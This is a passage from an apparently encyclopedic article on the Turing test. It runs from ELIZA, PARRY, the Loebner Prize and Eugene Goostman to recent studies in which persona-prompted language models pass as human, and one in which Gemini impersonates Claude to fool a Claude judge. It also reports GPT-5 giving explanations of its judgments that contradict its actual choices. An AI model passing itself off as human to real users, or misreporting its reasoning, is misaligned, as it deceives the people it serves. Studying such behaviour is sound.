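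The banknote comparison works better for pictures than for conversation, because anyone can reword a typed message and may destroy a mark hidden in it. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions finds the analogy interesting but argues that treating it as the centrepiece does not do justice to Dennett's case. A forged banknote becomes worthless once people recognise it, but a machine that explains tax forms well is just as useful after it says it is a machine. This difference helps Dennett's opponents; a law requiring machines to identify themselves would prevent the deception and keep most of the benefit.

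Some readers of Daily Nous accused Dennett of inconsistency. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict what it does, so they asked what could make a convincing machine counterfeit. Another reader answered that Dennett was writing about counterfeit *people*, and had never said that everything with beliefs is a person. On this view a machine could think and still be a counterfeit person, so Dennett could regard a win in the unrestricted game as excellent evidence of thinking and still want to stop anyone from playing it on people who had not agreed to play.

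### Tests without human likeness or human judges

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a machine could not pass by pretending. In 2011 he proposed Winograd schemas, named after Terry Winograd, the source of Dennett's parade permit example. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known schema, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big in one sentence and too small in the other. The machine has to say which object "it" refers to in each.

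People find Levesque's questions easy, and each has a right answer, so the test needs no interrogator and the program doesn't have to lie. Levesque wanted questions that a program could not answer by looking up which words usually occur together. A program that guessed between two answers to each question would have about a one in 475 million chance of getting at least 45 out of 50 right.

At a public competition in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent right. By 2019, a language model had scored about 90 per cent on a standard set of the questions after training on a large collection of similar ones. Two of Levesque's collaborators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later co-wrote a review called "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". Few researchers concluded from the higher scores that the programs had acquired ordinary common sense.

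The generalised test that Mitropolsky and colleagues proposed in 2026 keeps the conversation and drops the human beings. An agent B has to tell another copy of itself from an agent A that is imitating it, and each partner is equally likely. If p(A, B) is the probability that B, as judge, gets this right, A passes if

p(A, B) ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small allowance above guessing. Suppose that B recognises its own copies 70 per cent of the time and catches A 40 per cent of the time. Then p(A, B) is 0.55, and A passes if ε is 0.1 but not if it is 0.02.

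When A can imitate B, the researchers write A ≥ B. If B cannot also imitate A, they rank A strictly higher. The test can therefore compare machines by degree, a feature French had found lacking in Turing's version. The ranking may be circular, as when one chess player beats a second, who beats a third, who beats the first. The researchers therefore also give each agent an average score for its games as imitator and judge.

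A very capable A might fail only because it has never met a B, just as French's intelligent machine fails because it has never lived as a person. In one variant, A can therefore question a copy of B before the game. When the researchers tried this with language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro became much better at passing for Claude Opus 4.6, but some models did worse, possibly because they caricatured the copy they had met.

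Imitating and judging also proved to be different skills. GPT-5.4 fooled the other models in about 91 per cent of its games as imitator, but as judge it was right only 55 per cent of the time. Each comparison between two models used 50 to 80 games, so chance could easily move a result by ten percentage points, and small differences in the ranking are unreliable.

Deception is still part of the game. In one transcript, a Claude judge asked Gemini, which was posing as Claude, whether it was overdoing the part. Gemini admitted that it was performing because it knew it was being tested. The judge took this candour as typical of a reflective Claude and decided that it was talking to a copy of itself.

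The test also now rewards likeness to B instead of likeness to a human. Most of the judges asked about style or identity, and only a small minority relied entirely on questions about subjects such as logic, science or coding. When the researchers told the judges to ignore style and identity, most of the retested results stayed about the same, but some changed, especially with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. French would probably have doubted that the judges could fully obey, since he thought questions about ability always draw on the associations of whoever answers them.

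## Chatbot contests from 1966 to 2019

Decades before language models, some people mistook much simpler programs for humans. Critics of the Turing test often cite these programs as evidence that judges are too easily fooled. They have a point, but few of the people involved were taking part in anything close to the test Turing described.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, he named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion*. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum explained how the program worked, hoping readers would stop thinking of it as intelligent.

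The program looks for keywords and rearranges the user's own sentence around them. Its best-known set of rules makes it talk like a psychotherapist. If someone types "You are very helpful", it works like this:

1. It scans the sentence from left to right and finds the keyword "you". It also replaces "you" with "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the patterns listed under "you", one after another. The pattern "I remind you of" does not fit, but "I are", with any words before and after, does.
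3. It takes the words after "are" and puts a stock phrase in front of them. The reply is "What makes you think I am very helpful".
4. It moves on to the next stock phrase for that pattern, so a similar sentence will get a different reply next time.

Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA replies "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark that contained the word "my". Early in the conversation Weizenbaum published, a user mentions that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. ELIZA produces this perceptive-sounding question just by reusing the sentence it stored earlier.

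Weizenbaum had his program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Someone talking to the program makes the same assumption, and so supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks.

Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test", though the users were not comparing ELIZA with a person or trying to expose it as a machine. In a 1976 book he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. People later called this tendency to credit simple programs with understanding the "ELIZA effect". It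 can affect people who would correctly identify the machine in a Turing test, so it differs from being unable to tell a machine from a person.

Weizenbaum thought it was dangerous that a program could so easily seem to understand, because people were beginning to base important decisions on what computers printed. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether someone could draw valid conclusions from what they heard, not whether they could keep a conversation going. ELIZA would have failed that test because it discarded nearly everything its users typed. An examiner like the one in Turing's dialogue about Mr Pickwick would have revealed its lack of understanding within a question or two.

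### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, wrote a program called PARRY that simulated a paranoid patient. It classifies each input from the interviewer as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raises its anger score, a threat of electric shocks raises its fear score, and its mistrust score rises with both. The program then picks a prewritten reply that suits these scores and the topic. When it recognises nothing in the input, it may ask what the interviewer means or change the subject.

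Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and asked which patient was the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 wrong. They put the same question to 100 computer scientists, and of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 wrong.

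Both groups did about as well as chance. But with only 41 replies, the share of all psychiatrists who would have chosen correctly could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 66 per cent. The judges also could not ask their own questions and had to rely on interviewers who were trying to diagnose a patient, not detect a machine. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes a set-up in which a researcher corrected the interviewer's spelling before the message reached PARRY. Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail if experts could interview it themselves.

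Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought*, next tested a version of PARRY that picked at random from the same replies, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and 69 others judged the transcripts, 34 correctly and 35 incorrectly. This was no better than the result of the first trial, so PARRY's success in that trial was no evidence that its rules worked.

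Psychiatrists expect paranoid patients to be evasive and to say strange things, so the judges did not take such replies from either program as signs of a machine. They could see differences when Colby and Hilf asked them about particular qualities. For example, they gave the random replies about twice the patients' average score for bizarreness. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which patient is the machine is too coarse a question to help anyone improve a program.

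Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, calls this kind of trick "PARRY's finesse". He quotes Weizenbaum's parody of the trial, a supposed simulation of infantile autism that ran on a typewriter with no computer attached and never replied.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for an annual contest based on the Turing test. According to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016), the most human-like program each year won some money and a bronze medal, and the first program that judges could not distinguish from a person would win $100,000 and a gold medal. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Dennett chaired its committee, which included Weizenbaum, and Block and Shieber were among the referees.

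The committee knew that no program had a chance under Turing's rules, so it made the game easier. Each conversation had to stay on one topic, such as dry martinis or Shakespeare. The committee used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special expertise in computer science, and told them to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Each judge ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people. Computer trouble left only two human witnesses against six programs and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

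On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. But five of the ten judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a human. Three took Cynthia Clay, one of the humans, for a machine when she discussed Shakespeare, at least one of them because she knew too much. The judges accepted a program as human in eight of their sixty verdicts on programs. The scoring may explain one or two of these. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, so once only two humans remained, any judge who took Clay for a machine had to accept some program as human.

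Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic. Shieber points out that this is a style, not a topic, and that it made the program's failures look like jokes. When a judge contrasted a poet's whimsy with most people's, the program typed the remark back with "How do you know" in front of it, a trick that ELIZA had used 25 years earlier. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules forbade that. Shieber admired how Weintraub had exploited the rules and thought he deserved to win.

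Shieber also complained that the contest rewarded programs for inserting random typing errors. Turing's 1952 version of the test expressly allowed spelling mistakes, but its jury could ask about anything. The contest's judges had to stay on one topic and avoid trick questions, so they had few ways to detect a program that imitated human typing errors.

Shieber's main criticism was that a prize helps research only if it has a clear purpose and the task is just beyond existing technology. In 1959 Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977 using sciences already well understood in 1959. Shieber compared Loebner's contest to an imaginary annual prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. In his example, a man with springs on his shoes wins the first year, and everyone else builds bigger springs because nobody can invent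 the aerofoil in a year.

Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his primary aim was to develop the test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never tried. Shieber's article had the word "lessons" in its title, which Loebner took as proof that the contest would advance the study of the test. He argued that an annual prize gave entrants time for long-term work, since there would always be another contest. He added that better springs would have been useful too, because Mozart complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside.

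Shieber was closer to being right about research. Winning programs in the 2010s still relied mainly on handwritten rules for matching patterns in what people typed, and language models grew out of separate work on predicting text. Loebner was right that people would learn something about the test by running it, even if only how much the result depends on what the judges are allowed to ask.

The organisers later dropped the topic restriction. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, produced strong opinions about a couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before, and that the 1998 winner was presented as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. In a letter to Salon (2003), Loebner called the old restriction a "horrible rule" and asked how his contest now differed from the exercise Turing had described.

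Loebner (2001), in *Re: Turing Test question*, a message to Harnad, explained that the winner of the main prize had to handle sound and pictures as well as typed conversation. He had also wanted to include robotics, but could not persuade the committee, whose members later resigned together. A separate prize of $25,000 covered typed conversation alone. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) records that nobody had passed the test in the contest's first 25 years, and nobody did so before the last contest in 2019.

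### Eugene Goostman

The programmers Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began developing the chatbot Eugene Goostman in St Petersburg in 2001. The program played a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig and a father who was a gynaecologist. Veselov thought a boy of that age was "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". Judges could attribute the program's bad grammar to the boy being Ukrainian and its ignorance to his age.

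In June 2012, at a contest at Bletchley Park with thirty judges and five-minute conversations, Goostman convinced 29 per cent of the judges that it was human. On 7 June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, it convinced ten of thirty judges, or 33 per cent. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, who organised the 2014 event, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

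Warwick took his threshold of 30 per cent from Turing's forecast for about the year 2000, and critics replied that a forecast is not a pass mark. Even if 30 per cent were the right mark, thirty judges are too few to show that a program has reached it. A program that fooled only a quarter of judges in the long run would still fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five, and the contest had five programs.

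Warwick defended the result by pointing out that the event had included more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, had been independently verified, and had left the conversations unrestricted. He said that a true Turing test does not set questions or topics in advance. This is a fair answer to the claim that Weintraub's program had already passed in 1991 by fooling half the judges. Each judge in 2014 also talked to a hidden human alongside each program, as Turing's game requires.

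But a judge who is free to ask anything may still accept poor answers from a child. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less charitable when he questioned Goostman shortly after the announcement. The program failed to answer whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4", and it gave the same answer for an ant. It also kept asking about Aaronson's job. A real 13-year-old would know how many legs a camel has, whatever his native language. In *The New Yorker*, Gary Marcus wrote that untrained judges might mistake the program's wit for reality, but that anyone who knows how such systems work would notice its constant deflection.

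The score of 33 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same judges rated the hidden humans as human. At a festival in India in 2011, voters rated the chatbot Cleverbot human 59 per cent of the time, far more often than Goostman's judges did. But they rated the real people human only 63 per cent of the time, so they were apparently poor at telling the two apart.

Including a deliberately weak program for comparison would also have helped, as the random version of PARRY did in 1973 and ELIZA has in recent experiments. If Warwick's judges had judged ELIZA to be human a quarter of the time, most of Goostman's success would have been due to their leniency.

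## Turing tests of large language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California, San Diego, have run a series of Turing tests with large language models. Their results are easier to interpret than Eugene Goostman's score because Jones and Bergen also report how the same interrogators judged real people and ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online game in which each player questioned a single witness. Players judged OpenAI's model GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 per cent of games with the most successful of several prompts, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA and 66 per cent for real people. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a controlled version with five-minute conversations. The figures were 54 per cent for GPT-4,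 22 per cent for ELIZA and 67 per cent for real people. Jones and Bergen called this a pass because 54 per cent is about what guessing would produce, but interrogators judged real people to be human 13 percentage points more often than they did GPT-4.

*Human or Not?*, a much bigger two-party game, attracted about 1.5 million players in 2023. They chatted for two minutes with either another player or one of several language models playing invented characters. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players identified their partners correctly in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of games against a machine. Temtsin and colleagues point out that when two people were paired, each was trying to identify the other, so a player could deliberately act like a chatbot to mislead their partner. That would have made real people harder to recognise, and Turing's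 rules give the human witness no reason to do it.

### The three-party experiment

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen's preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported a three-party test, which is harder for a machine than a two-party one. The final article, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, added a longer experiment.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students from their own university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as interrogator and four as witness. Interrogators saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and could send each witness one message at a time. After up to five minutes, they chose the witness they thought was human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023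 games.

The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen tested all three models with a basic prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included the human witnesses' instructions, some recent news, and facts the participants would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA had a persona prompt, which added the character of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this character after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study.

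| Machine | Games won with students | Games won with online workers | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
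| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA at almost everything else, so a low win rate can be a poor measure of a machine's abilities.

### What counted as a pass

Before collecting the data, Jones and Bergen registered their prediction that the machines with the persona prompt would pass. They counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent, the rate that guessing would produce. "Significantly below" usually means that a machine exactly as convincing as people would do so badly by chance less than one time in twenty.

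This rule is lenient when there are few games. LLaMA won 49 of its 108 games with students and passed, because a machine exactly as convincing as people would do that badly or worse about one time in five. But LLaMA's true win rate with students could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent, and a machine with a true rate of 42 per cent would pass a test of this size about half the time. GPT-4.5 also passed with online workers even without the persona prompt, although it won only 32 of 76 games, and it might well have failed with more games.

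ELIZA's low win rate shows that the interrogators were not simply guessing, but not how small a difference they would have noticed.

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt passes even without the lenient rule. Its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups, and in each group guessing would produce such a result less than one time in a thousand. More games would measure its win rate more precisely, but are very unlikely to bring it below 50 per cent under the same conditions. GPT-4.5 therefore provides the best evidence that a machine has passed a short three-party test. The evidence for LLaMA is much weaker, at least with students.

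### Fifteen-minute games

A typical conversation in the first experiment had eight messages, so an interrogator usually saw about four replies from each witness. To find out whether more time would help, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people through Prolific and made every game last the full fifteen minutes. The typical conversation now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the persona prompt.

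Across 396 games, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMA with the persona prompt in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. GPT-5's rate was only just significantly above one half after a correction for testing several machines. Interrogators still could not reliably pick the human over either language model.

These results don't isolate the effect of the extra ten minutes on the best machine, because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5. The comparison is fairer for LLaMA, which was given a persona prompt and tested with online workers in both experiments. Its win rate fell from 65 per cent in the five-minute games to 56 per cent in the fifteen-minute games, but with about 150 games in each experiment, a fall of that size could be due to chance. In the shorter games, interrogators tended to do better against LLaMA when the conversation lasted longer, but in the fifteen-minute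 games, those who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Extra time may help a little, but tripling it did not enable people to identify the machines.

### What interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, asking about such things as the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included tests of knowledge or reasoning, the sort of thing Turing had in mind when he wrote about chess and arithmetic. One game could include several kinds of question, so the percentages overlap.

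The reasons they gave afterwards were similar. They most often mentioned the style of the writing, such as a typing error, then how smoothly the conversation had gone. Some could say only that their choice felt right.

Interrogators generally did best when they steered the conversation off its usual course, though few tried. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether this tactic itself helped or whether skilful interrogators were just more likely to use it. Verdicts were also more accurate when they rested on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness did not know, since a model must avoid showing more knowledge than a person would have if it is to pass as human.

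Interrogators judged witnesses on more than cleverness. Many who took ELIZA for a human did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI. Some may have been careless, but others reasoned from assumptions about how chatbots behave that were wrong for ELIZA, which dates from the 1960s.

### How a machine can seem more human than a person

GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the people it played against because interrogators can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. An interrogator who expects machines to write politely, thoroughly and with correct punctuation will mistake a machine that writes short, casual messages for a person, and a person who writes carefully for a machine.

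A win rate of 73 per cent also means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people in one sense, because interrogators would have been right 73 per cent of the time if they had always chosen the witness who seemed *less* human. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in this respect as well. If both witnesses were people, one might regularly win because of his personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine. Under Turing's scoring, too, a machine does not fail by deceiving the interrogator more often than necessary.

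The comparison between GPT-4.5 and the people was not quite even, because GPT-4.5 had detailed advice on what kind of person to be, while the human witnesses were just themselves. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but nobody has yet tried this.

The models did much worse without such advice, even though the basic prompt described the game. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. A later experiment in Finland casts some doubt on this, at least for newer models.

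### Two experiments without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues think a fixed time limit departs from Turing's instructions, and they got a very different result without one. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, and the human witness sat in another. Everyone practised with the equipment first. To give a verdict, the interrogator put a sticky note reading "HUMAN" on one laptop and "COMPUTER" on the other. Following Turing's 1952 rule about experts, the researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students from these games.

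Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. In another 37 games, a man pretended to be a woman, and interrogators identified the players correctly in only 16. Copeland's rule requires a machine to do as well as the men, so GPT-4-Turbo needed to deceive interrogators in about 21 games rather than one. With so few games, its true win rate might be above 10 per cent, but it is very unlikely to be close to the men's.

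The games with the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, and those with the man and the woman about 24. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers found that machines pass. Their data give this little support, since game length did not significantly predict whether the interrogator was right, and the few interrogators who decided within five minutes were all correct. Time limits could still matter, because people were free to stop as soon as they felt sure, and those who needed 14 minutes might have done much worse if stopped after five.

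An experiment in Finland also had no time limit, but the interrogators' accuracy was close to chance. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected Finnish interrogators to identify the machine. Language models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In earlier games without machines, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

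The machine was ChatGPT 5.2. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a persona prompt. It proposed a Finn aged between 18 and 35 who types quickly, forgets things, sometimes dodges questions and does not try to sound intelligent. The researchers used this prompt, adding only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human witness's.

Thirty-six people completed the experiment in May 2026. Each interrogator asked both witnesses at least three questions, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 interrogators were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers scored this as

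(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03,

where 1 would mean that everyone was right and 0 is what guessing would produce. Among the 33 who reached a decision, the true rate of correct verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent. The model therefore passed under the rule that the researchers had registered beforehand, but the experiment was too small to show that Finns in general are merely guessing.

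Its most useful finding is that interrogators were usually wrong when they relied on colloquial language. They mentioned it as a reason for their choice in 23 of the 178 question-and-answer rounds, always as a sign of a human, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. They knew colloquial Finnish well but did not know that a machine could write it. One interrogator, who asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves, preferred an answer with a missing comma and a casual verb form to one that recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen.

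The design may have helped the machine. The machine was given the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue, and witnesses in a Turing test don't get that information about each other. Each participant was an interrogator and a witness at the same time, so people may have put less thought into their own answers. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions and everyone judged everyone else. People there also sometimes mistook models for humans, though a group discussion gives each judge less chance to question one witness closely.

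### Judges who cannot ask questions

Telling a person from a machine is harder for someone who only reads a conversation than for someone who takes part in it. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) gave transcripts of earlier Turing tests to new human judges and to AI models, and the judges found GPT-4 more human than the human participants.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that judges who read transcripts of conversations recognised the machine speakers only 47 per cent of the time. Other judges, who put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, identified the machine every time, even though some could ask only one question. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts came from several other models and kept to set topics. Still, it is a reason not to treat results from transcripts as results of Turing's game, in which the interrogator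 chooses the questions.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, ran a much larger experiment of the kind in which judges only read. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about an event such as a lie or a misunderstanding, then two correct answers to a question about it. One answer came from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5, which had not been told to imitate people. Half the participants had to identify the human's answer and half the machine's.

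The researchers measured performance on a scale on which guessing would score 0. People judging GPT-4's answers scored 1.36 when asked to find the machine and 1.10 when asked to find the human. For GPT-5's answers, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. The newer model was harder to recognise even though nobody had asked it to pretend to be human. People did better when they had to find the machine, although both groups compared the same pairs of texts. Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators which witness was human, and nobody has tested whether asking which was the machine would have helped in a live game.

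A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could still distinguish human answers from GPT-4's with about 98 per cent accuracy, and from GPT-5's with about 93 per cent. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did. GPT-5 did not, but many people still treated a long answer as a sign of a machine. People who often used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's answer, apparently because they had learned to notice more useful features.

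GPT-5 also acted as a judge and scored above 2 in both tasks, much better than people. GPT-4 had done worse than people, and when it had to find the human's answer, it was wrong more than half the time. But GPT-5's explanations of its choices were unreliable. For example, according to its explanations, it treated detailed answers as typical of a machine, but in its actual choices it did the opposite.

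This supports Hayes and Ford's worry that a better judge might find differences that ordinary interrogators miss. The experiment cannot show how far this applies to the San Diego games, because it used written answers to a story rather than conversations, and the models were not trying to pass as human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) allows a more direct investigation by turning 557 pairs of conversations from those games into a test for automated judges.

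People can be better judges than machines in spoken conversations, where a machine has to get its voice right as well as its words. *Human or Machine?* (2026) compared people and nine AI models on such conversations. People were right 73 per cent of the time overall, and 84 per cent of the time when a person was talking to a machine. The models averaged 45 per cent overall, and several of them classed nearly everything as human.

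### Imitating one particular person

All these machines played invented characters, whose details the interrogators could not check. Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder with the Personal Imitation Game, where a machine imitates a real person in front of his friends. An interrogator chats with two players, someone he knows and an impersonator, and has ten minutes to decide which is which.

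The first players were ten groups of three people who knew each other well. Interrogators picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing. This is partly because the players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions that would reveal the answer.

The researchers then built a machine to impersonate Wellyanto, the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an autobiography he had written, a personality test, notes on his writing style, and an archive of about 434,000 messages he had sent or received over ten years. Before each reply, the program searched the archive for exchanges similar to the current conversation and gave them to the model.

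Twenty of Wellyanto's friends played as interrogators or impersonators. When the machine competed against a friend who was also pretending to be Wellyanto, interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against Wellyanto himself, they chose him in 13 of 20. Either result could have come from guessing. The machine's true win rate against Wellyanto could be anywhere from 18 to 57 per cent, so the experiment does not show whether his friends can tell him from the machine.

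Interrogators also did not know that a machine was playing until the session was over. When the researchers asked at the end, 6 of the 20 participants suspected that one of the players had been an AI. People who think they are choosing between two friends have no reason to look for signs of a machine, so this was a test of personal resemblance more than a Turing test. The machine tended to be recognisable because it overused Wellyanto's emojis and favourite phrases and rarely disagreed with anyone, though he often did.

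### Why the results differ

Most of these experiments differ in several ways at once, so it's hard to say why GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games in San Diego while GPT-4-Turbo won 3 per cent in New Zealand. The clearest evidence is about the prompt, because Jones and Bergen assigned prompts at random within a single experiment. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent and LLaMA's from 38 to 56. In their earlier two-party experiments, interrogators judged GPT-4o human 77 per cent of the time when it had a persona prompt. Without one, the same model won 21 per cent of its three-party games, though the change of game probably accounts for part of that gap.

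The prompt in New Zealand also described a character, a student at the university, but it told the model to write formally and make frequent grammatical mistakes, a combination that may have looked unnatural. The San Diego results suggest that a more casual character would have done better, though this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even with the basic prompt, the language models in San Diego won between 17 and 28 per cent of their games with students, well above the 3 per cent in New Zealand.

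The age of the model may explain some of the remaining difference in results. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and interrogators easily identified the still older GPT-3.5-Turbo. In a small experiment that Temtsin and colleagues describe, the interrogator identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 seven-minute games. But the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also did badly without a persona prompt.

Time is a weaker explanation than Temtsin and colleagues suggest. The Finnish games lasted at least half an hour and their results were still close to chance, so unlimited time is not enough by itself for interrogators to identify a machine. The obvious next experiment would put a recent model with Jones and Bergen's persona prompt into the New Zealand rooms, and give some interrogators unlimited time and others five minutes. If those with unlimited time still could not find the human, it would be very hard to maintain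 that current models pass only because the test is short.

The New Zealand interrogators may also have paid more attention. They came to a quiet room, practised and played once. Participants in the San Diego experiments played over the internet, where a phone call or another browser window could distract them, and each was the interrogator in several games. No one has compared the two settings directly.

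Sharing a background with the human witness probably helps interrogators. Across all the machines, the San Diego students picked the human in 61 per cent of games, and the online workers in 47 per cent. The students could ask each other about campus life, and they did better with nearly every kind of question. They were also about eighteen years younger on average and took part for course credit instead of money, so the shared campus may not explain the difference. Most of them still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student. The Finns shared a language and a country but did no better than guessing.

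A narrower shared experience might be more useful. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This seems to conflict with the San Diego finding that questions about human experience were among the least effective. One possible reason for the difference is that almost everyone has to judge a description of wind on the face by whether it sounds right, while a climber knows what it is like to be afraid on a particular kind of rock.

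The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the 2023 online game, players who knew more about language models were more accurate. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. But participants rated their own knowledge and may have overestimated it. None of these experiments specifically recruited experts in AI or psychology. The clues that Zhao and colleagues found in written answers suggest that an expert who had studied hundreds of transcripts might do much better.

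Practice could help ordinary interrogators too. More experienced players did better in the 2023 game. In the three-party experiment, more experienced online workers also did better, but more experienced students did not. Interrogators in that experiment never learned after a round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to correct a mistaken idea about how machines write.

Paying interrogators for correct verdicts might also improve their accuracy, but this is untested. Jones and Bergen offered no such bonus, and they suggest that interrogators might be more careful if more depended on the answer. Wellyanto and colleagues paid winners in their games between people, but in the rounds with the machine they paid everyone the same amount regardless of the result. Someone deciding whether to send money to a stranger online has a much stronger reason to ask awkward questions than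 a student earning course credit.

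## Whether Turing's forecasts came true

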